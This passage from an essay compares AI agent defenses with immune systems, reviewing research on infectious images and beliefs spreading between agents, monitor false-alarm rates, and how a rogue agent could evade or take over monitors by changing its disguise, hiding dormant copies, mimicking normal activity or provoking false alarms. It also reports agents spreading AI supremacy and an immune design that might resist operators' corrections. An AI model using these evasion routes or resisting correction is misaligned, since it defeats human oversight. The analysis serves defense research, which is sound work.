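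Gu and colleagues altered an image so that the agents' memory search would keep selecting it and the model would respond to it with harmful text, then placed it in one agent's album. Each agent that received the image stored it and later sent it on. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all the agents were infected. The infection spread exponentially, and the researchers calculated that infecting a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

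The setup favored the attacker because every agent stored whatever image it received. All the agents also shared one model, so their failures were correlated despite their different personalities. Gu and colleagues worked out that the infection would die away if agents recovered fast enough relative to the rate of spread, but they left open how to build a defense that achieved this.

### A cure that spreads like the disease

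*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offered one a year later. The name refers to the mild cattle disease that Edward Jenner used in 1796 to protect people against smallpox. The paper assumes that a defender controls only a few agents and can't change the others, which is realistic when the agents belong to many owners.

They ran a version of the same simulation with 128 agents, 4 of them defenders. A defender uses a language model to check its own answers for harmful content. When it finds some, it traces the image responsible and produces a "cure". The cure is an image that leads to ordinary answers and that the agents' memory search ranks above the infectious one. The defender sends the cure out in its normal chats. Agents that receive it stop selecting the infectious image and pass the cure on instead.

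Without defenders, the infection reached at least 99 percent of the agents. With four defenders, it peaked at 55 to 78 percent, depending on the attack, and by round 50 no more than about 3 percent were still infected, though roughly 90 percent had been infected at some point. With 16 defenders, the peak fell to about 40 percent.

The cure was therefore much better at ending epidemics than at preventing them. That would be good enough if infected agents only wrote offensive text. If they moved money or deleted files, most of the damage would happen before they recovered. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the cure can't restore information the agents lost.

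The defenders managed this with a mediocre detector. In tests on single answers, it missed harmful content in 12.5 percent of cases and raised a false alarm in 2.8 percent. A miss mattered little because a defender usually encountered the infectious image several times and needed only one correct detection to start the cure.

Cowpox also bears on the dispute between Sandberg and Yudkowsky over whether defense has a natural advantage. An infectious image has to win the memory search and also make the model misbehave, while a cure only has to win the search, which is similar to Sandberg's argument that an antibody only has to stick. Wu and colleagues conclude that a cure exists for every infectious image. They let the attacker study the cure and release an improved image in round 65, and the second wave infected fewer agents than the first. Someone still has to make a new cure after each new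 attack, but the defender's task is easier each time.

However, the advantage depends on a flaw in the agents' memory that lets both the attack and the cure spread. Fixing the flaw would stop both, and the cure would not work against an attacker who didn't rely on it. Wu and colleagues tested only one environment, in which all the agents queried the same model, and they expect both the attack and the defense to need changes in other settings.

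### Biases and ideas that pass between agents

An infection can also spread through text, without a doctored image. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied subliminal prompting, in which seemingly meaningless text shifts a model's preferences. For example, a certain three-digit number makes one language model more likely to name the lion as its favorite animal. The researchers told the first of six agents to love such a number and let the agents talk in a chain, each only to the next. They excluded the few conversations that mentioned the animal linked to the number.

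The bias still spread from agent to agent. Averaged over ten such numbers, the first agent named the lion 427 times as often as it normally would, and the sixth agent 3.1 times as often. Random numbers also raised the rate, so some of the increase came from just talking about a number. Compared with random numbers, the rate was 20 times as high for the first agent and about twice as high for the sixth. In the sixth agent, the effect was still statistically significant for only three of the ten animals.

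The researchers also tested whether dishonesty, a more serious trait than a preference for lions, could spread in this way. They picked the numbers that made a model most and least accurate on a test of common misconceptions, then ran conversations among three agents. Accuracy differed by 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points between the best and worst numbers, and by 0.4 to 1.0 points on average. By comparison, the model scored 78.7 percent with ordinary instructions and 63.4 percent when explicitly misaligned. Weckbecker and colleagues call the effect modest. The first version of the paper had "Viral Misalignment" in its title, but the version for the machine learning conference ICML is called *Thought Virus: Spreading Subliminal Biases in Multi-Agent Systems*.

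Even a small effect is a problem for an AI immune system, because a monitor that read every message would find nothing suspicious in a number. Variety among models should help, because the link between a number and an animal depends on the model. An agent that runs on a different model may pick up the preference for the number without the bias toward the animal.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread openly, through agents persuading one another. A language model wrote candidate messages, and the researchers kept and varied the ones that spread best. In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and one had instructions to convert the others to a cause. In another, agents met in pairs and forgot the conversation afterward, so an idea survived only if an agent wrote it into its own files.

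Harmless causes, such as concern for whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. AI supremacy, the belief that AI systems should dominate people, took hold among coding agents that ran on Gemini 3 Flash or DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. More capable models were not always more resistant. In the chain of pairs, where messages asked agents to carry out an action, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

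Some infected agents treated an uninfected colleague the way an immune system treats a pathogen. They labeled it hostile and discussed how to isolate or "purge" it. Such talk was common when the cause was harmful, but seriously harmful actions were rare.

The most effective defense also took the least effort. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to an agent's standing instructions that warned about self-spreading ideas. Agents with the warning were almost completely immune, even to new messages the researchers designed to overcome it. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to delete the idea, so the cure spread through conversation and did not depend on a flaw in any agent's memory.

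Ordinary precautions would help too, such as stopping agents from editing the file that sets their standing instructions. Infected agents passed the idea on in 55 percent of attempts if they had saved it in that file, but in only 17 percent if they had saved it elsewhere.

Papadopoulos and colleagues call the threat "real but currently limited". On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, they found several attempts to spread such ideas but no evidence that any had been very successful. These results are encouraging about contagion, but they are much weaker evidence about a capable rogue agent. The warning worked because the agents could recognize a suspicious request. A rogue agent might make requests that look like ordinary work, or it might run copies of itself without needing to persuade anyone.

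### An immune system on paper

None of these experiments combines detection, cure and memory in one system. Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, drew up a design that does. They want to build the defenses into each agent instead of placing them around it, and they arrange them in six layers:

- **Layer 0, hardware:** a chip proves the agent's identity and shows that nobody has altered its software.
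- **Layer 1, barriers:** isolation and input filters limit what can reach the agent, regardless of how it reasons.
- **Layer 2, innate defense:** fixed rules and known signatures give a response within microseconds.
- **Layer 3, adaptive defense:** the agent develops a new countermeasure when it meets an unfamiliar attack.
- **Layer 4, governance:** audits check the messages and chains of trust between agents.
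- **Layer 5, collective immunity:** agents share countermeasures with one another.

Shen and colleagues call a countermeasure a vaccine. Some vaccines are rules outside the model, such as a list of tools that the agent may use. People can read and reverse these rules, but a skillful attacker may persuade the agent to get around them. Other vaccines adjust the model's internal calculations, which makes them harder to bypass this way but also harder to build and check. Before release, a simulator named after the thymus tests each vaccine on harmless behavior and rejects it if its autoimmunity rate, the share of that behavior it blocks, is too high. This step uses the same idea as Forrest's negative selection, from 32 years earlier.

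An agent that has a successful vaccine sends it to the others in a standard message that identifies the attack and includes the countermeasure, an expiry date and a signature tied to the sender's hardware. Other agents verify the signature before they load the vaccine. If this worked, one agent's recovery could protect thousands of others.

There are several reasons to doubt this approach. A valid signature shows which agent sent a vaccine, but not that the vaccine is safe, and Shen and colleagues themselves warn that compromised agents could distribute malicious ones. The message identifies an attack by a hash, a short code calculated from the attack's pattern. With an ordinary cryptographic hash, changing one character of the attack produces a completely different code, so the vaccine would recognize only exact copies, but agents in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues often reworded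 ideas as they passed them on. Vaccines that adjust a model's internals transfer most easily between agents that share a model, which are also the agents most likely to fall to the same attack.

A more basic problem is that this immune system protects the agent. Shen and colleagues concede that an immunized agent with poor values may put its own preservation ahead of human welfare. If a rogue agent had these defenses, they might treat its operators' attempts to correct it as an infection. The body doesn't have this problem because its immune system protects the whole organism and can attack a cell that turns cancerous.

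The design is also untested. Shen and colleagues call it a conceptual framework and say they have not yet run large-scale experiments on false alarms, response times or how quickly attacks escape the vaccines. They add that checking every step of an agent's reasoning may be too slow for real-time use.

Other specialists also consider the field immature. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop of 30 experts from universities, companies and governments, held in Valencia in March 2026. The workshop did not test any defenses, so its conclusions are informed opinion. The participants treated detecting, containing and recovering from agents' failures as problems for future research. They thought the tools for explaining and documenting what agents do were at an early stage and could support human judgment but not replace it.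 They also cautioned that agents may behave differently alongside other agents than in isolated tests, and may change their behavior when they recognize a test. This caution applies to the experiments on AI agents described above, which all took place in closed test environments.

The workshop also raised a practical problem that better detectors would not solve. An agent's work often runs through several companies' models, tools and data. A supervisor may see only the final result when the decisive step happened inside another company's service and that company holds the logs.

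## How often would the defenders attack the wrong target?

Shen and colleagues want to test every countermeasure on harmless behavior before releasing it, because a defense can damage the thing it protects. In an autoimmune failure, defenders cause harm by attacking a harmless target. The human body has several safeguards against such failures, but millions of people still have autoimmune diseases.

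### How the body learns to spare itself

Many of the immune system's randomly generated receptors bind the body's own molecules. *Autoimmune lymphoproliferative immunodeficiencies (ALPID) in childhood*, a medical review, reports that this is true of up to 75 percent of the antibodies made by immature B cells. Some of these self-binding cells die, some rearrange their receptor genes to make a new receptor, and others survive but stop responding.

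T cells go through a similar test in the thymus, which Forrest and colleagues copied for their file detectors. The test removes most T cells that bind the body's own proteins but misses many that bind them weakly. Killer T cells that match the body's own protein fragments are about as common as inexperienced ones that match foreign fragments, according to *Cross-Activation of Regulatory T Cells by Self Antigens*. A stricter test would leave fewer self-matching cells in the blood, but it would also discard cells whose receptors might fit a future virus.

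Until the 1990s, many researchers thought this test was the body's only protection against its own immune system. In 1995 Shimon Sakaguchi discovered a class of T cells that restrain other immune cells. In 2001 Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell traced a mouse strain's severe autoimmune disease to a mutation in a gene they named Foxp3, and showed that mutations in the human version cause a serious autoimmune disease called IPEX. Two years later, Sakaguchi showed that Foxp3 governs the development of the cells he had found, now known as regulatory T cells. Karolinska Institutet's *The 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (2025) explains this work, for which the three shared the prize. IPEX shows that the thymus alone cannot prevent autoimmune disease, and that a fault in one gene can disable the cells that restrain the immune system.

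The body also requires a second signal before it attacks. A T cell that recognizes a fragment on a dendritic cell also needs a signal from other proteins on that cell, which bind a receptor on the T cell called CD28. *Understanding Autoimmunity* describes this signal as essential for full activation. Dendritic cells display far more of these proteins after detecting microbes or tissue damage, so an attack usually needs both a match to the target and a sign that something is wrong. A T cell that finds a match without the second signal tends to become unresponsive.

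Engineers have noticed the value of this arrangement. *AIS for Misbehavior Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2009), a paper on networks of small radio sensors, points out that many bacteria entering the body are harmless, so reacting to everything foreign would produce false alarms.

### How often the safeguards fail

About 4.6 percent of people in the United States, or more than 15 million, have a diagnosed autoimmune disease, according to *Estimation of prevalence of autoimmune diseases in the United States* (Abend, He and colleagues, 2024), which searched the records of six large medical systems for 105 diseases. Estimates elsewhere are higher. *Sex-specific and regional differences in the prevalence of diagnosed autoimmune diseases* found that 8.6 percent of people with public health insurance in Germany had at least one of 31 diseases. A British study of 22 million people found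 a share of about 10 percent for only 19 diseases, according to *Evolving understanding of autoimmune mechanisms and new therapeutic strategies of autoimmune disorders*.

Part of the gap comes from how researchers count. Abend and colleagues counted a patient only after two diagnoses at least 30 days apart, because American doctors sometimes record a provisional diagnosis to justify a test. For the six diseases they checked, accepting a single diagnosis would have raised the number of cases by 31 to 53 percent. Some older estimates also counted a person with two diseases twice. Even by the lowest estimate, about one person in 22 has an immune system that attacks some part of the body.

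Sepsis kills many more people. *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021* (*The Lancet Global Health*, 2025) defines it as a life-threatening "dysregulated host response to infection" that leads to organ failure. The study estimated 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths in 2021, nearly a third of all deaths worldwide, according to the Global Sepsis Alliance's *New Global Estimates from The Lancet* (2025). The pandemic made that year unusual. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* gives 14.1 million deaths for 2019 and attributes 7.89 million of the 2021 deaths to COVID-19.

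Overreaction did not cause all of these deaths. The infection also does damage, and about 5.8 million of the people who died in 2021 had an underlying cause other than infection, such as a stroke. Sepsis can also weaken immunity, as the title of the review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* indicates. The estimates themselves come from statistical models. So 21.4 million is best read as an upper limit on deaths from harmful overreaction in sepsis. The true number could be a small fraction of that and still be very large.

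### Joy's objection

Bill Joy applied this problem to Drexler's active shield against runaway nanomachines. In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote of the shield that "nothing could prevent it from developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere itself". He thought shields against dangerous robots and engineered organisms would have similar problems, with side effects at least as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic alternative, which meant giving up the development of the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

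Joy gave no argument for his claim that nothing could prevent a shield from attacking the biosphere, and the body is a partial counterexample. The thymus, regulatory T cells and the second signal keep most people free of autoimmune disease for life. But he doesn't need a claim that strong. One person's immune system can't attack anyone else, but there is only one biosphere, so even a small chance that its shield would attack it might be unacceptable.

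The objection is weaker if the defense has less power. Joy was writing about machines that could destroy replicators anywhere on Earth. An AI monitor that can only pause an agent for ten minutes could do much less harm by mistake, though it would also be less useful against a rogue agent.

### Ten rogue agents in a million

Even an accurate monitor would mostly flag harmless agents, because rogue agents would be rare. Suppose 10 out of a million agents are rogue, and a monitor catches 99 percent of rogue agents and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. It would flag about 10 rogue agents and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged agent in a thousand would be rogue.

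Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The 1 percent error rate applies to a huge number of harmless agents and the 99 percent success rate to a tiny number of rogue ones, so false alarms far outnumber correct detections. If half of all agents were rogue, 99 percent of the flagged agents would be rogue too.

Requiring several alarms before acting greatly reduces mistaken attacks if the alarms are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one monitor doesn't make a false alarm from another more likely.

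| Alarms required | Harmless agents flagged | Rogue agents flagged | Share of flagged agents that are rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 2 | about 100 | 9.8 | 9% |
| 3 | about 1 | 9.7 | 91% |

Requiring extra alarms barely reduces detection here because each monitor catches nearly every rogue agent. If each caught only 80 percent, defenders who required three alarms would catch about half of them.

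The assumption that the monitors' false alarms are independent is weak. Suppose that 2,000 of the million agents do something legitimate that looks suspicious to every monitor, such as copying a company's files to a backup server overnight. Requiring more monitors to agree will never reduce the number of harmless agents flagged below 2,000. Monitors that run on the same underlying model probably share many false alarms, and those that run on different companies' models may share some too, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

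False alarms accumulate with repeated checks. If a monitor with a 1 percent false-alarm rate checks every agent once a day and its errors are independent from day to day, a harmless agent has a 26 percent chance of being flagged within 30 days and a 97 percent chance within a year. If the errors are not independent, the monitor will flag the same agents repeatedly. That may be better in practice, since people could investigate those agents once and exempt them, but the exemptions would be an attractive place for a rogue agent to hide.

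### What an error rate of 1 to 5 percent means

Shen and colleagues suggest rejecting any countermeasure whose autoimmunity rate, the share of harmless test behaviors it blocks, exceeds a threshold, typically 1 to 5 percent. When an agent combines several countermeasures that adjust its model, the limit applies to all of them together. A countermeasure must also leave the agent's reasoning about as consistent with its goal as it was before.

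The rate is per behavior, not per agent as in the calculation above. Blocking one action is much milder than shutting an agent down, but agents take many actions. If a task has 100 steps and each has an independent 1 percent chance of a wrongful block, the agent has a 37 percent chance of finishing without interruption. If the chance of a wrongful block is 5 percent per step, that falls to 0.6 percent. These are the highest rates the design would allow, and a good countermeasure might do much better, but a limit of 5 percent looks far too loose for long tasks.

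A countermeasure in this design can let an action pass, block it, quarantine it or raise an alert, but the formula counts only blocks. A countermeasure that quarantined every harmless action would therefore get a perfect score of zero. The test set also draws on the agent's past behavior, so it can't show how a countermeasure will treat a legitimate task the agent has never done.

Shen and colleagues note that a limit set too low would leave agents open to attack and one set too high would paralyze them. They say formal methods for choosing the best value are underdeveloped. The right value depends on how much damage each mistake does. Cowpox, the spreading cure, could tolerate a few false alarms because its defenders responded only by sending out another image, but the same error rate would be disastrous in a system that permanently deleted agents.

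### When a defense disables what it protects

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to Falcon, its software for detecting attacks on customers' computers. The update made Falcon look for a piece of data that was not there. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the entire machine. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but airlines, hospitals and banks relied on many of them. Airlines canceled thousands of flights.

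CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many affected computers crashed every time they started and couldn't download the correction. Technicians had to restart them in a special mode and delete the faulty file, often by hand. Full recovery took some organizations days.

The Falcon failure was a malfunction, not strictly an autoimmune failure, because Falcon did not mistake a harmless program for an attacker. An April 2010 update to McAfee's antivirus software comes closer. It misidentified an essential Windows file as a virus and quarantined it, and many computers running Windows XP lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly. Both programs could do so much harm because they had the deep access that a defender needs. The failures were also correlated, since every affected machine received the same bad update. CrowdStrike later said it would release such updates in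 stages, which limits the damage from a bad update but delays a good one during a real attack.

AI defenders could do similar damage without any faulty update. Lichfield (2025), in *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, describes a fictional disaster in July 2028, in an essay for Bloomberg that the security expert Bruce Schneier republished on his website. It begins with a minor bug at a company that manages traffic for much of the internet. The disaster then unfolds like this:

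1. Internet companies' AI agents automatically rent servers from other cloud providers.
2. The agents guarding those providers mistake the flood of requests for a cyberattack. They lock out new customers and slow down existing ones.
3. Companies with their own servers switch to them, and electricity demand jumps.
4. Agents at the power utilities respond with rolling blackouts.
5. Millions of self-driving cars lose their connection and pull over, and ambulances get stuck in the traffic.

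Meanwhile, investors' trading agents react to one another and throw the stock market into chaos. Hundreds of people die before engineers restore order.

The agents in this story all do what their owners want, so none of them is rogue. Because the story is fiction, it isn't evidence of how likely such a disaster is, but it shows how the independence assumption in the base-rate calculation could fail. Every cloud provider sees the same surge at the same moment and raises a false alarm, so checking with another provider would only confirm the mistake.

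In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised a related worry about financial markets. She warned that trading agents could cause a "market meltdown" by all reacting to one signal in the same way (The Next Web, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). Lichfield thinks such failures get little attention partly because companies will pay to protect themselves against attacks, while preventing a failure of the whole system falls to governments. He suggests that developers test how different companies' models interact and publish the results.

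### Provoking the defenders

A rogue agent could also cause these mistakes on purpose, which might be easier than defeating the defenders directly. To remove a harmless agent that is in its way, it would only have to make that agent look suspicious.

A rogue agent that wanted to disable a hospital's staff-scheduling software could send the scheduling agent messages full of text that monitors associate with attacks, so that the text shows up in the scheduling agent's logs. If monitors learn to recognize attacks from samples that other agents report, a rogue agent could also submit a sample that mixes malicious code with code from a popular harmless program. A careless system might then learn to attack the harmless program everywhere. Or the rogue agent could imitate the surge in Lichfield's story by sending enough traffic to make cloud providers lock out their own customers.

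Something similar happens in the body by accident. Some strains of the bacterium that causes strep throat have proteins that resemble proteins in the human heart. An immune response to the bacterium can then damage the heart, as happens in rheumatic fever. The bacterium gains nothing obvious from this, but a rogue agent could provoke such a misdirected attack on purpose.

A rogue agent would also benefit if people lost trust in the monitors. If reviewers can examine 200 flagged agents a day, the 10,000 false alarms from a single monitor would take them 50 days. If they examined only agents that set off a second alarm too, the remaining 100 would take half a day. An attacker who could set off both alarms on thousands of harmless agents would bring back the backlog. Reviewers might then ignore alarms, raise the threshold or turn the monitors off.

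This undermines the calculation in the table. An attacker who understands both monitors can fool them at the same time, even if their accidental errors are independent. The table therefore shows the best case, and an estimate for a defense under attack would be much worse.

### Cheaper mistakes

Defenders could accept that they will make mistakes and limit the harm each one does. The base-rate table suggests how to match the response to the evidence. Pausing every flagged agent is worthwhile if leaving a rogue agent running does more harm than pausing all the harmless agents flagged with it. After one alarm, there are about 1,000 harmless agents for each rogue one, so the rogue agent has to do at least 1,000 times as much harm as pausing one harmless agent. After two alarms, the threshold falls to about 10 times as much harm, and after three, to about a tenth as much.

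A graded response follows from these numbers. After one alarm, a monitor could record the agent's actions more closely and limit how fast it can work. After two, it could cut the agent off from money, new servers and other agents. Permanent deletion would require a third alarm or a human decision. The mild first step matters because waiting is dangerous too. If a rogue agent doubles its copies every ten minutes, one copy becomes 64 during an hour's wait for a second alarm. Limiting the agent's speed might reduce that number.

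Quarantine is usually better than deletion because people can reverse it, letting a wrongly paused agent resume its work with its memory intact. However, the pause may have permanent effects, such as a missed medicine delivery. *Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness* (2025) gives a small example of the harm from excessive quarantine, using a system that isolates suspicious training data. When the threshold is too strict, the system catches nearly all the sabotaged data but also withholds so much clean data that the model lacks the examples it needs. People can reverse a quarantine only if they can lift it without relying on the quarantined system. In the CrowdStrike outage, withdrawing the update did not restore computers that could no longer receive instructions.

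Of the three remedies, requiring a second signal reduces mistakes the most, provided that the signal comes from a different kind of evidence. The body pairs recognition of a target with signs of microbes or damage. An AI defense could similarly pair a monitor's judgment that an agent is behaving strangely with a report from outside the monitoring system, such as a bank reporting missing money or a company finding stolen passwords. The overnight backups in the earlier example would set off every behavior monitor, but no bank would report a theft, so a defense that required both signals would not attack them. An attacker could still fake outside reports, but it would have to fool both the bank and the monitor.

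The drawback is that this rule would miss a rogue agent that quietly gathered servers and did no visible harm, because it would never trigger the second signal. Defenders would have to choose between acting on behavior alone, with many more mistakes, and waiting for damage that might be irreversible by the time anyone noticed it. For agents that can do great harm in one step, such as those that control a power grid, it may be better to limit what they can do in advance than to rely on either signal.

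Someone also has to decide when to release a quarantined agent and who is liable for a wrongful quarantine. Shen and colleagues say that responsibility becomes ambiguous when an immune system blocks a legitimate operation on its own, and they leave the question open. A defense spread across many companies would need an answer, because the owner of the paused agent may have no contract with the company whose monitor paused it. The obvious solution is an authority that hears appeals and can overrule the monitors, somewhat as regulatory T cells restrain other immune cells. But this would bring back some of the central control that distributed defense was meant to avoid, and a rogue agent that gained influence over the authority could have its own quarantine lifted.

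## How do invaders hide from an immune system or take it over, and could a rogue AI do the same?

Most invaders that beat an immune system do so before it catches them, unlike a rogue agent that talks an authority into lifting its quarantine. Evasion is any way an invader avoids being recognized or removed. Infections and cancers have evolved many forms of it, and five of them have fairly clear counterparts among AI systems.

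### Changing the surface

Trypanosomes are single-celled parasites that cause sleeping sickness in parts of Africa. They live in the blood, where antibodies can easily reach them. About 10 million copies of a single protein cover each parasite, according to *A structural classification of the variant surface glycoproteins of the African trypanosome*. Antibodies that bind this protein clear most of the parasites, but by then a few have switched to a different protein that those antibodies don't fit. Their descendants multiply until the body makes new antibodies, and the cycle usually continues until drugs end the infection or the patient dies. *Escaping the immune system by DNA repair and recombination in African trypanosomes* reports that the parasite has about 2,000 genes for these proteins, including broken ones, at least ten times as many as other microbes that use this method.

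A rogue agent could similarly change its accounts, servers, wording or code after each detection. A trypanosome switches blindly among stored disguises, but a rogue agent could write new ones and choose those most likely to work. Countermeasures that recognize only exact copies of an attack would do little to stop it.

The agent would always need processors and money. Trypanosomes also have parts that never change, but the coat over those parts is packed so tightly that antibodies can hardly reach them. A rogue agent could protect itself in the same way by renting servers through intermediaries.

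### Lying dormant

After a cold sore heals, the herpes virus stays in nerve cells near the face. It makes almost no protein there, so killer T cells have very few viral fragments to detect. Months or years later, the virus becomes active again and causes another sore.

Immune cells swallow the bacteria that cause tuberculosis but often fail to kill them, and other immune cells then build a wall around the infected cells. Some bacteria can live inside the wall for decades, barely growing. Most people who carry them never fall ill, but the bacteria can break out if the person's immune system weakens.

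The AI counterpart of a dormant invader is a copy that nobody is running. A rogue agent built on OpenClaw could leave copies of its few small files in thousands of places. A monitor that judges agents by their behavior can't detect these copies while they are inactive.

A dormant copy does no harm, and it counts as contained under the definition used here. Defenders would still have to stay alert for it indefinitely. The body does this fairly well with memory cells, but a company might cut its monitoring budget after a few quiet years.

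### Destroying the defenders

HIV infects helper T cells. Without treatment, their number falls over several years until the patient can die of infections that healthy people barely notice. HIV also benefits from the immune response to it, because it reproduces best in T cells that have been activated to fight an infection.

An AI monitor would be an attractive target for the same reason. It needs access to other agents' logs and the power to pause those agents, so a rogue agent that took it over would gain both and stop the monitor from detecting threats. Defenders can reduce the risk by giving each monitor only the permissions it needs. A monitor that can read logs but not change anything is less useful to an attacker, though somebody else then has to act on its alarms.

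### Looking like the body

Some invaders resemble the body so closely that attacking them would mean attacking healthy tissue. Immunologists call this resemblance molecular mimicry. Many strains of the bacterium that causes strep throat surround themselves with a capsule of hyaluronic acid, which is also a normal part of human skin and joints, so antibodies have little foreign material to bind to.

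A rogue agent could imitate ordinary business activity, and a stolen certificate would make the imitation more convincing. But if it takes only the actions an ordinary agent takes, at an ordinary pace, it grows slowly. Forcing a rogue agent to look harmless therefore slows its growth even if the defense never finds it, although slow growth can still become a problem if nobody stops it.

### Cancer, the cell that was always trusted

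Cancer starts in one of the body's own cells. Mutations build up, often over decades, until the cell's descendants multiply without limit. Nearly all of their proteins are normal, and the thymus has already destroyed most of the T cells that would bind strongly to normal proteins.

Killer T cells destroy some cancers early because mutated genes can produce proteins that look foreign. But they kill the most visible cancer cells and leave those that display fewer protein fragments or carry a protein that switches T cells off. Over time, this selection makes the tumor harder for the immune system to detect or attack.

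The same thing could happen to AI systems. Suppose developers retrain a model each time a monitor catches it misbehaving. The training may remove all the misbehavior or only the kinds the monitor can detect, and the alarms would stop in both cases.

Cancer is the closest biological match for a trusted AI system that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop obeying people, a scenario Bostrom named the treacherous turn. The AI case looks worse, though. A tumor has no plan and seems harmless early on because it is small and nearly normal, whereas an AI system might understand that it is being watched and behave well on purpose.

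Cancer is also the best analogy for a rogue copy of the defenders' own model. Such a copy would have run alongside the defenders, so it would have information about what they look for and might have their credentials. The defenders might also evaluate it too leniently.

There is some evidence on this last point. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate how correct or risky an action was, either in a fresh conversation or right after the model had taken it. Models were more lenient right after taking the action. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, and 0 out of 10 right after doing it.

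This bias is a bigger problem for agents that check their own work than for separate monitors. It was much weaker when a model rated another model's actions, and telling a model that it had written something was not enough to cause the bias. A monitor that sees the actions of a rogue copy of itself in a fresh conversation should therefore avoid most of it.

Judges can still be biased toward models that make similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) had nine models judge whether other models' answers were right, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' actual accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a more capable Llama model right 67 percent of the time.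 On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. This bias need not involve any loyalty between models, because a judge that shares a misconception can't recognize it as an error. Neither experiment tested whether a monitor would protect another model from being shut down, a question that *Peer-preservation in frontier models* (2026) addresses.

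### A cancer that spreads from body to body

Most cancers die with the patient. One exception is a cancer that spreads among Tasmanian devils, meat-eating marsupials about the size of a small dog. In 1996 observers in northeast Tasmania noticed devils with large tumors on their faces. Devils often bite one another when they mate or fight over food, and a bite can transfer living cancer cells. All the tumors descend from the cells of one female devil that probably lived in the 1980s. The disease kills almost every animal that catches it.

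Cunningham, Comte and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying 25 years of disease-caused declines in Tasmanian devil populations*, combined trapping records with 35 years of spotlight counts along country roads. They estimated that the wild population fell by about two-thirds, from 53,000 in 1996 to 16,900 in 2020. By then the disease had reached more than 90 percent of the devils' range and cut local densities by 82 percent. Older accounts start from a much higher population. *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours*, for example, puts it at 130,000 to 150,000 in the early 1990s. The newer estimate is better supported and implies that fewer animals were lost.

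The tumor's success is puzzling because its cells come from another devil. A devil's immune system should reject them as a person's body rejects a badly matched kidney. Researchers first suspected inbreeding, because devils have low genetic diversity and their immune systems might mistake the tumor's cells for their own.

Later evidence points more toward the tumor. *Variants in the host genome may inhibit tumour growth* attributes the tumor's high infection rates partly to the cancer cells reducing the molecules that display protein fragments on their surface, which leaves T cells little to check. That explanation is incomplete, because a second transmissible cancer, reported in devils in 2016, still makes a component those molecules need, and how it avoids rejection is unclear.

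Low diversity also did not stop the devils from adapting. *Rapid evolutionary response to a transmissible cancer in Tasmanian devils* (Epstein, Jones and colleagues, 2016) found genetic signs that separate populations were evolving in similar ways in response to the disease. Some devils have since recovered without treatment. According to *The devil in more detail* (Storfer, Beer and colleagues, 2025), the average infected devil once passed the disease to about 3.5 others and now passes it to about one. A critic showed that the original analysis had overestimated the tumor's mutation rate, but a reanalysis still found that transmission had declined.

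Early models predicted that the disease might wipe out the species, because devils bite one another during mating even when few are left. Storfer and colleagues, who did much of the later research, now consider extinction unlikely. In one set of 100-year simulations, the tumor died out in 57 percent of runs, devils and tumor both survived in 22 percent, and the devils died out in 21 percent. In a newer model that includes evolution in both the devils and the tumor, devils survived in 77 percent of runs. Both models still give a high chance of extinction, roughly one in five, and neither predicts a full recovery.

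The AI counterpart would be a rogue copy of a widely used model that spread from the company where it arose to others running the same model, where monitors might not detect it as foreign. The devils' recovery is only partly reassuring, because it took more than 20 years, came after most of the animals had died, and relied on inherited differences between devils, which identical copies of a model lack. People also kept a reserve of healthy devils by breeding them in zoos, and later on an island that the disease had never reached. Clean backups on machines with no network connection would serve the same purpose.

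### Does each extra monitor make deception harder?

Many monitors are much harder to deceive than one if they are independent. Suppose each of ten monitors has a 30 percent chance of missing a rogue agent. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. If a single shared blind spot accounts for every miss, the chance is still 30 percent, the same as for one monitor.

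Real monitors would fall somewhere in between. Suppose that 5 percent of rogue agents are invisible to every monitor, and that the monitors err independently on the rest. If each monitor still misses 30 percent overall, it must miss about 26 percent of the remaining agents. The chance that all m monitors miss a rogue agent is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.263^m.

| Monitors | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a 5% shared blind spot | All miss, if every miss is shared |
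|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 11.6% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 6.7% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 5.1% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 5.0% | 30% |

With the small shared blind spot, the second and third monitors help a lot, but the last five add almost nothing, and even a thousand monitors would miss 5 percent.

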